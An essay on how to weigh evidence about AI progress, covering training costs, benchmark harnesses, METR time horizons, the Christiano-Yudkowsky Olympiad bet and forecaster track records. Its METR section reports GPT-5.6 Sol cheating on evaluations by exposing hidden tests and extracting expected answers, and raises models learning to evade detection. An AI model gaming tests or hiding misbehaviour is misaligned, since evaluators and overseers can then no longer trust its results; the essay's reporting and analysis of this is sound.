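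DeepSeek's technical report said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The billions, by contrast, paid for chips, staff and many other projects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a closer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, nine to twelve months earlier. He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability usually falls about fourfold a year, and he allowed another factor of two because he considered V3 the weaker model. By that estimate, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American ones. If Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, that would be $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported.

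With this comparison, the likelihood ratio between "costs have broken from their trend" and "costs are falling as usual" is near 1. But that result depends heavily on Amodei's figure for how fast costs normally fall. If they halved each year instead of falling fourfold, the expected cost would be $10 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend by a wide margin. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since his company competes with DeepSeek and his essay argued for keeping advanced chips out of China. He gave no exact cost for Sonnet that an outsider could check.

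The trend explains the price but not who achieved it. Amodei thought it notable that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving, and anyone who had believed Chinese labs were years behind had reason to change their mind. It was still unclear how lower costs would affect demand for chips. Some investors expected companies to buy fewer, while Amodei expected them to spend the savings on training better models.

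### GPT-5: a test of scaling without the scale

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some observers found it a smaller step than its name had led them to expect and concluded that scaling had stopped working. Their argument depended on GPT-5 having used much more compute than its predecessors. The following month, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, judged in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a model from earlier that year.

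Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether extra compute still brings large gains. She believes OpenAI used ten times as much compute as before, and she gives a modest improvement a 20 per cent chance if scaling still works and a 60 per cent chance if it has stalled. When the improvement turns out to be modest, her probability that scaling still works falls to 25 per cent. She then learns that compute probably went down. With less compute, a modest improvement is about equally likely whether or not scaling still works, so she should go back to roughly 50 per cent.

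GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less compute, so OpenAI's methods had improved. Epoch explained that the company had concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text, in which reinforcement learning can teach it to reason through problems. A sceptic about scaling could still reply that OpenAI would have trained a larger model if that had been the better investment. Epoch answered that the new techniques were probably not ready for use at GPT-4.5's scale and that OpenAI was in a hurry. That is plausible, but outsiders have less evidence about the company's motives than about its compute, and even the compute figure was an estimate because OpenAI had not published one.

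### GPT-6 Astra: one model, two harnesses

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the test, confirmed the 99.9 per cent score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but also gave the same model a score of 62.7 per cent.

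The gap came from the harness. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses older material when a session grows long (compaction).

OpenAI argued for these features in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its engineers found in the logs that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

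ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
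| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The effort setting hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in that harness scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort in the other.

The most widely shared comparison put Astra at 99.9 per cent and Sol at 7.8, but the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW, a technology news site, admitted that its launch coverage had left out this caveat. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. An observer who learns this should make a smaller update about Astra, but in the same direction, because the gain falls from 92 points to 55, which is still very large. The gain is also large when both models retain their reasoning, from 38.3 per cent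 for Sol to 99.9 for Astra, although Sol's figure comes from the public games and Astra's from a set that ARC Prize mostly keeps private.

Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should pass under those conditions. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use, which makes the higher score the better guide to what its customers can do. Neither feature is specific to games, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI designed them just to pass this test. ARC Prize had stronger reservations about a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code and wrote maze solvers and patrol predictors for its own use. It said that those results measured the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no such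 help.

The harness gap soon became part of an argument about AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to Astra. It also quotes critics who attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. They are wrong about ARC-AGI-3, because letting a model keep its earlier reasoning is not the same as tuning its instructions. But a high score on these games is far from enough to support Brockman's claim. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are not open-ended like the real world.

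Broader measures moved less. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

One part of ARC Prize's own update depended less on the choice between the two scores. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had hypothesised that AI systems would need far more actions than people even on games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize concluded that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

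### GPT-5.6 Sol: three ways to score cheating

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts that involved cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, its usual practice, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes (METR, 2026).

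METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In some attempts, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026), a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, two Anthropic models. A horizon of 270 hours would mean it could handle jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The two figures are more than four doublings apart, so if horizons doubled every six months, the choice of scoring rule would make as much difference as over two years of progress.

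Each rule for scoring the cheating attempts depends on an assumption about what Sol would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting them as successes assumes that finding a loophole takes as much skill as doing the work. Discarding them assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, but this left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR's 95 per cent interval for that method runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Even the standard method gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

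METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The time-horizon test had a likelihood ratio near 1, so METR relied on its prior and its other evidence. Someone who had seen only one figure would have called Sol unremarkable if it was the lowest and a breakthrough if it was the highest. In either case, the scoring details should have moved them back towards what they believed before.

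Changes to METR's test do not usually matter this much. In January, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new figures fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones.

The cheating is also evidence about how Sol behaves, though it is less clear whether that evidence is reassuring or worrying. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported open misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. But a real improvement in behaviour would look the same from outside. METR says that telling the two apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a test before release does not provide.

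### Why some details settled more than others

Technical details most reliably changed people's updates when they corrected a comparison people were already making. Anyone who compares Astra's score with Sol's accepts that the comparison should be fair, so the harness matters to them whether or not they are impressed by AI. The same is true of the compute behind GPT-5 and the number of frames MuZero would have needed. People agree on what a different number would mean, even if they dispute the estimates.

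More often, people used details about the mechanism to support opposing interpretations. GPT-3's unchanged architecture made it dull to nostalgebraist and exciting to Gwern. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's simplicity had impressed Yudkowsky more than Hanson. Had GPT-3 needed a new architecture, nostalgebraist would presumably have been more impressed and Gwern less sure about scaling, so both were responding to the evidence. By contrast, if a critic dismisses Astra's 99.9 per cent because of the harness, but would have dismissed 62.7 per cent as far from perfect, the critic's opinion doesn't depend on the harness.

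Companies can be just as selective about which details they look for. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's score was puzzlingly low, and wrote that it had previously traced low scores on a public benchmark to a generic harness. A developer has much less reason to search for a flaw that raised its score. OpenAI's finding still holds, since ARC Prize later ran both harnesses itself and found a gap with Astra too. But if developers investigate only disappointing results, most published corrections will raise scores.

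### What the laboratories choose to disclose

Close reading can't recover what a company leaves out. OpenAI credits Astra to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which would fit almost any cause of the improvement. It released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi found the release's benchmark graphs "somewhat selected", as such graphs usually are. The first graph showed a rival model's cost at its most expensive setting, and some graphs included only OpenAI's models.

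Outside testers help, but they often work on terms the company sets. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after their review, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public facts, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

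Missing information can also change the trend that outsiders see. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) discusses METR's November 2026 report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi says that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single step at Mythos. Data from unreleased models ruled that out. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on whether the acceleration will last.

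The same month, Naam reached a much less dramatic view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argued that time-horizon charts overstate what AI can do in real research, because tests favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time had grown far more slowly from June to October than in those charts. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released figures of the same detail and quality. Zvi and Naam might both be right, since models can improve quickly on tests while their gains on everyday work lag behind. But they also drew on different companies' disclosures, and comparable figures from Anthropic on real tasks would help to show whether their disagreement is due more to the gap between tests and everyday work or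 to differences between the companies.

### What a mechanism leaves open

Even someone who fully understands how a model works may be unable to predict what a larger one will do. nostalgebraist understood GPT-3's design well, and in his 2021 draft he forecast that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". He expected them to produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but thought this would achieve little. Five years later, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture.

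The forecast was about size, and developers have since added much more than size, including the post-training that Epoch described. So despite the forecast's apparent failure, it isn't clear what a larger GPT-3 would have done on its own. Gwern's forecast had a similar gap. In a follow-up two years after GPT-3, Gwern said that the scaling curves still had not bent. But those curves show how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as it grows, and his original essay had asked how anyone could tell which abilities would appear at which point. nostalgebraist had pointed out the same weakness. Enthusiasts needed to know how much extra compute would noticeably increase intelligence, and the curve for text prediction didn't show this.

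Measuring an ability directly avoids that problem but can still mislead. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) looks at how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had made a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, they estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in their test, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, was above their forecast for 2028.

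## How much credit does a correct forecast earn?

A forecaster earns credit only relative to others who forecast the same event, so credit is easiest to judge when two people publish different probabilities beforehand. Christiano and Yudkowsky did this after an exchange in November 2021. They disagreed about how soon an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils in which about 8 per cent of contestants receive gold.

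### The bet on the Olympiad

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out his and Yudkowsky's predictions about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and what he would conclude from each outcome. He first thought a gold was well over five years away. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, put the chance of gold at 16 per cent or more.

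Yudkowsky and Christiano chose the Olympiad question partly because they couldn't find a better one. Yudkowsky had named several events that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, but none would settle anything soon. Christiano had looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement there either. The Olympiad question would at least have an answer by 2025. But Christiano described the bet as mostly a "brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

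To score the bet, he imagined an observer who takes a weighted average of several forecasters' probabilities. After every event, the observer multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened. If the two men start with equal weights, a gold multiplies Yudkowsky's by 0.16 and Christiano's by 0.08, so the weights become 67 to 33, a gain of one bit for Yudkowsky. Without a gold, the multipliers would have been 0.84 for Yudkowsky and 0.92 for Christiano. Christiano's weight would have grown by a factor of only about 1.10 relative to Yudkowsky's, or an eighth of a bit, making the weights 52 to 48 in Christiano's favor.

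Christiano stood to lose more than he could gain because both men thought he was much more likely to win. By their own probabilities, Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1) and Yudkowsky about 0.05. Either man would have needed at least twenty such bets to expect a lead of one bit, which is why Christiano called these updates "slow going" and wished for a bigger portfolio.

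Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold unlikely, so both scored poorly when it came. Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, where lower is better and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One commenter on the 2022 post gave 30 per cent and could offer no reason beyond an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. On a logarithmic score, that commenter beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, nearly the margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

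Yudkowsky's "at least" also left unclear how much credit he would get for being right. If he had said 40 per cent, he would have gained 2.3 bits from a gold, but lost 0.6 bits without one instead of an eighth of a bit. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if he won, and asked him to publish a higher number in advance if so. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16 per cent.

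Another commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested factors of 1.05 for a gold and 1.005 for no gold. A factor of 1.05 means that a gold was only 5 per cent more probable if Yudkowsky was the better judge of AI than if Christiano was. Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the doubling followed from the arithmetic, but that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, while observers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He moved the doubling to a footnote and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

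### The results of July 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's model solved five of the six problems and that the contest's own graders gave it 35 of 42 points. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours a day. A year earlier, Google's specialised systems earned 28 points, a silver-medal score, but experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days.

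OpenAI says its experimental model solved the same five problems without tools or internet access. The company had three former medallists grade the proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports both results and notes that 35 points was exactly the threshold for gold. Prediction market prices had implied that a gold that year was unlikely.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between such results and those of human contestants. A team leader could give the students several days per problem, let them work together, submit only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw if they all failed. Students who might not reliably earn a bronze under normal conditions could then reliably earn a gold. Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported AI result whose methods the company hadn't disclosed beforehand. Official grading resolves only part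 of this concern, because the IMO confirmed that Google's proofs were correct but did not check the system that produced them.

Christiano had anticipated many of these problems. Before the contest, he commented on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain when he would concede. The developers had to build the system before 15 July, and it had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours. It could generate many candidate proofs if it chose one itself, but a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won gold. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

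The dispute over terms was mainly about dates. Christiano's forecast was about a gold by an AI built before the contest, whereas Yudkowsky's was about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Manifold traders argued over whether a newer model that solved the 2024 problems would count, and Christiano told them he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. He later wrote that he would have put the probability at about 10 per cent if developers had until December to attempt the 2025 problems. The July results met the stricter deadline.

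If the two men had kept the open-source rule of the IMO Grand Challenge, the public challenge on which they based their question, the same proofs would have earned Christiano his eighth of a bit. The rule required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest, and neither company had released its winning model by then. Yudkowsky had rejected the rule in 2021 because it could make the forecast fail even if the capability existed. A Manifold question with a weaker requirement, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved to "no" that July. In another market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, which depended on the Grand Challenge or a similar prize, "yes" traded late at a tenth of a cent.

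Neither AI solved problem 6, the hardest, so the event Christiano had given a 4 per cent chance did not happen. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the result "not super clear cut" for this reason. But Christiano had listed gold as a separate prediction, and Yudkowsky had given no probability for the hardest problem to compare with Christiano's.

Christiano appears to have accepted that he lost. A later comment on his 2022 post reports that the Manifold market resolved to "yes", "with Paul confirming". Before the contest, Yudkowsky had said on the market's page that he and Christiano would work out how their debate had settled and, he hoped, write it up. It is less clear whether they did.

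### What the gold meant for Christiano's own forecasts

In 2022 Christiano also wrote down how a gold would change his views about AI. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25 per cent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise to far beyond human ability, from 30 per cent to perhaps 50. The implied likelihood ratios are 2 and 2.3. The first happens to match the doubling of Yudkowsky's weight, but it is about AI, and someone who had never heard of Yudkowsky could have made the same update.

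Christiano thought a gold only 8 per cent likely, so by conservation of expected evidence he needed to lower his estimates very little if no AI won one. His 25 per cent would have fallen to about 23.7, and his 30 per cent to about 28.3. He had also said that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems. That happened, so his plan called for estimates somewhat below 40 and 50 per cent.

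An observer can update about AI and also give Yudkowsky credit without counting the gold twice. Suppose she gives the two men equal weight on transformative AI by 2040, with Christiano at 25 per cent and Yudkowsky at 60, which is an invented figure. Her average is 42.5 per cent. If the gold moves Christiano to 40 and leaves Yudkowsky at 60, the average rises to 50. Doubling Yudkowsky's weight then raises it to about 53, while multiplying his weight by the commenter's factor of 1.05 instead would add only 0.2 points. In either case, the direct evidence about AI accounts for most of the rise.

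The method behind the gold also affects the size of the direct update. Christiano had planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff because he thought a gold would show that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on slow, smooth scaling. He thought any gold might well come from a more traditional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold. But OpenAI said it had used a general reasoning model with very little Olympiad-specific work. If that is true, the gold looks more like a product of general progress than he had imagined, which weakens his reason for the second update. Outsiders couldn't check how general the model was, and the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that nobody had yet seen direct evidence of it. Google gave its model extra mathematical training, good solutions to study and hints on how to approach the problems, so its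 gold fits Christiano's original reason better.

The year's problems were also unusually favourable. More than 15 per cent of contestants solved problem 3, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had explained beforehand how to interpret the possible results. Its follow-up, *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, concluded that the five solved problems had not required new capabilities. That is a good reason to update less about AI, but Yudkowsky still earns his bit, because both men were forecasting whether an AI would win gold in any of four contests, and Christiano had explicitly allowed for a lucky year when he settled on 8 per cent.

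The bet had little bearing on their larger disagreement. Christiano had warned in advance that it would provide little evidence about the deep facts of intelligence or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving. When the result arrived, one reader of his post admitted losing track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement.

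### Does predicting beat explaining afterwards?

After the contest, Cole Wyeth wrote that the gold was "obviously going to happen" and not an update for anyone paying attention. Garrett Baker, who had expected Google DeepMind to do it first, replied that it could still have come earlier or later, or from another company. Someone who explains the gold afterwards may hold the same theory as someone who predicted it, and philosophers disagree about whether the theory deserves equal belief in both cases.

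The philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example in 1988. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 come out as written. Suppose the two lists are identical. Both people then make the same prediction, and the same 99 tosses support it, yet almost everyone would trust the second person's hundredth entry and treat the first person's as a guess.

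The odds form of Bayes' rule explains why. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 2⁹⁹ chance of matching all 99 tosses, while someone with a reliable method would nearly always match them. The match therefore multiplies the odds that the second person has such a method by almost 2⁹⁹. The first person would have written down 99 correct results with or without a method, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Maher concluded that a successful prediction supports a theory by showing that the method behind it is reliable. He thought this was also why chemists came to trust Mendeleev's periodic table more for predicting elements that were later discovered than for fitting the ones they already knew.

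Colin Howson and Allan Franklin argued in 1991 that Maher's examples did not support his conclusion. They defended the view that only the fit between theory and evidence counts, no matter when someone proposed the theory. The coin example also differs from most of science because nobody can inspect the second person's method. If she had a plan of the machine that tossed the coin, an observer could judge the hundredth entry from the plan, without relying on her record.

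Roger White argued in 2003 that correctly predicting data supports a theory more than being built to fit them, even for observers who fully understand the theory and all the evidence its author used. When a theorist builds a theory to fit certain data, her intention explains the fit, whether or not she is good at finding true theories. It can't explain a fit to data she didn't use, so that fit is some evidence that her choice of theory was reliably aimed at the truth. A critic could answer that observers who have weighed the theory and the evidence correctly have no further use for facts about the theorist. White's argument is easier to accept if observers may have misjudged how well the evidence supports the theory, because they can then learn something from her success that their own reading missed.

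Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober proposed a more practical explanation in 2004. They imagined Penny Predictor, who forms a theory from one set of data and correctly predicts a second, and Annie Accommodator, who forms hers from both sets. Annie's theory may suffer from overfitting, which means matching accidents in the data as well as the pattern behind them. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through ten points exactly and miss the eleventh by a long way. Statisticians guard against this with a penalty for complexity. One such measure, the Akaike information criterion, amounts to scoring a model as

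log-likelihood − k

where the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data (using natural logarithms) and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The ten-parameter curve beats a straight line, which has two, only if its log-likelihood is more than 8 higher. If Annie uses a safeguard of this kind, Hitchcock and Sober see nothing wrong with her method, and her theory may even be better than Penny's because it draws on more data. Penny's success is most useful to people who can't check whether either of them overfitted.

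The Olympiad result would be easy to overfit. Both systems failed only on problem 6, a hard combinatorics problem, so after July 2025 someone could propose that AI can solve any Olympiad problem except hard combinatorics. That exception fits perfectly because it was drawn from the only failure. But Christiano had doubted in advance that language models could solve such problems, so for him the same exception was a successful prediction, even though he lost the bet.

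Barnes treats a prediction as an endorsement of a theory, so some of the credit for a success goes to the forecaster's background reasons for believing the theory. Those reasons then lend the theory further support. Someone who endorses the theory only after the result is known may have no reason beyond its fit with the evidence. Barnes accepts that this makes no difference to people who judge theories entirely by their own reading of the evidence, but it matters to those who also give weight to what others believe.

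The reply that only fit matters is therefore strongest when anyone can calculate definite probabilities from a theory. Few theories of AI progress allow this. Yudkowsky published no calculation deriving 16 per cent from his theory, so an outsider cannot say how probable a gold was under the theory. The bit he earned is evidence about his judgement and, much less directly, about his theory.

### Choosing the forecaster after the event

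Christiano and Yudkowsky named each other as opponents before anyone knew the result. More often, people first hear of a forecaster because a forecast came true, so they have to ask how many other people made forecasts.

Suppose 64 commentators answer six yes-or-no questions about AI. One is an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, and the other 63 toss coins. The expert has a 53 per cent chance of getting all six right, compared with 1 in 64 for each coin-tosser. A perfect record multiplies the odds that a commentator is the expert by 34, which is about five bits of evidence. But those odds started at 1 to 63, so they rise only to 34 to 63, and a commentator with a perfect record is still more likely to be a coin-tosser. If Owen, who goes by records, noticed a commentator because of her perfect record and then started from even odds, he would wrongly be 97 per cent sure that she was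 the expert.

There were many forecasts about the Olympiad too. After the result, Mikhail Samin recalled that in 2023 he had bet that an AI was more than 70 per cent likely to win gold by 2027. He added that he was also more than 70 per cent confident that AI would "literally kill everyone". His bet deserves credit, but an observer who learned of it only after it succeeded should remember that people whose similar bets failed would have had less reason to mention them. One correct forecast about a mathematics contest is also weak evidence on whether AI will kill everyone, which is a very different question.

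The choice of opponent can have a similar effect. One commenter on Christiano's post in 2022 believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16 per cent. If so, Yudkowsky may have earned his bit more because Christiano's number was unusually low than because he had any special foresight. Christiano said this made him uneasy and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. He thought most academics in AI would have sided with him, but nobody had surveyed either group.

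Christiano wrote in 2025 that Yudkowsky had also selected the question, by picking out the Christiano forecast he disagreed with most. The oddest of a forecaster's predictions is more likely than most to be a mistake, so the bet probably made Christiano look like a worse forecaster than a random sample of his predictions would have. Christiano also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own domain, a common error, and had kept his final number low partly to be consistent with his first reaction. But he didn't blame the loss on these biases alone, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

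Technical skill would not have been a safe way to choose a forecaster either. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30 per cent by July 2025 on MATH, a set of problems much easier than the Olympiad's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### Are people who make correct bold calls accurate overall?

Forecasters with poor judgement can make more correct bold predictions than those with good judgement. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this result from a formal model of forecasting and found it consistent with two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional economists. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often, and some of those predictions come true (NYU Stern, *The Fallacy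 of the Perfect Crystal Ball*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies announce 1,000 new AI methods and 20 turn out to be breakthroughs. Early tests look promising for 16 of the 20, but also for 98 of the other 980. An excitable forecaster predicts a breakthrough whenever the tests look promising, and is right 16 times out of 114. A careful forecaster notices that only 14 per cent of promising methods succeed and never predicts a breakthrough. The excitable forecaster can point to 16 famous successes, but was wrong about 102 methods (98 false alarms and 4 missed breakthroughs). The careful forecaster has no famous successes, but was wrong about only the 20 breakthroughs.

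Denrell and Fang's field data were forecasts that about 50 economists gave the Wall Street Journal between mid-2002 and mid-2005, on measures such as inflation and unemployment. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 per cent above or below the average forecast. Economists with better records on extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate across all outcomes. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a Harvard Business Review interview with Denrell (2013), reports that the forecaster with the most correct unusual calls, six, was also the least accurate overall, with a deviation of 41.5 per cent compared with a more typical 17.4.

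A critic on Daily Speculations, a finance website, objected that three years of old data was too little and asked why the study started and stopped when it did. The critic had worked on forecasting studies but had never seen this one's measure before. These are fair objections to relying on the survey's exact numbers, since three years contain few extreme outcomes and one person's six successes are a small sample. They don't affect the formal argument, which depends only on extreme outcomes being rare and some forecasters overreacting.

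The argument also doesn't make every correct bold call a bad sign. Suppose a third forecaster has better tests, whose results look promising for the same 16 breakthroughs but for only 4 of the other methods. She predicts a breakthrough 20 times and is right 16 times. An observer who knows only that someone correctly called one of those 16 can't tell whether it was her or the excitable forecaster, because the likelihood ratio between them is 1. They differ in their false alarms, 4 against 98, which are the forecasts people are least likely to remember.

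Denrell warned that early luck can also produce later success. A firm that has a lucky year starts the next with an advantage, so even a run of successes may be due in large part to luck in the first year. Similarly, a forecaster who becomes famous for one call may gain access to better-informed people, and their later forecasts could then improve even if their judgement doesn't.

Applying a proper scoring rule to every forecast stops forecasters from earning credit just for making bold calls. If the excitable forecaster gives each promising method a 90 per cent chance, the average Brier score on those 114 methods is 0.70. The careful forecaster, who gives each of them 14 per cent, scores a better 0.12. Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was not a bold call like the excitable forecaster's, because he too thought a gold unlikely and would have lost only an eighth of a bit without one. Someone who had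 confidently predicted a gold at every contest from 2022 onwards would also have been right in 2025, after being wrong three times.

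## Do tournament records show whom to trust about AI?

In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. The organisers score every answer, so a forecaster can't become known for one success while her misses go uncounted. Tournaments on world politics have shown that some people forecast better than others year after year. Tournaments on AI have had far fewer questions, and people with excellent general records have sometimes expected much less AI progress than occurred.

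### Does forecasting skill last?

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. Questions covered topics such as naval clashes in the South China Sea and the gap between Spanish and German bond yields, and the group with the best Brier scores won. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) describe its methods in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The project recruited volunteers worldwide. It trained some of them in probabilistic reasoning, which improved their accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent, and put some in online teams, which did better than volunteers working alone. Each year it moved the most accurate 2 per cent, the superforecasters, into elite teams.

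AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2 per cent of them would have finished in the top 2 per cent again. Across all the volunteers, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, so some of a top forecaster's lead was luck but most of it lasted. Someone who finished two standard deviations better than average could expect to finish about 1.3 standard deviations better the following year.

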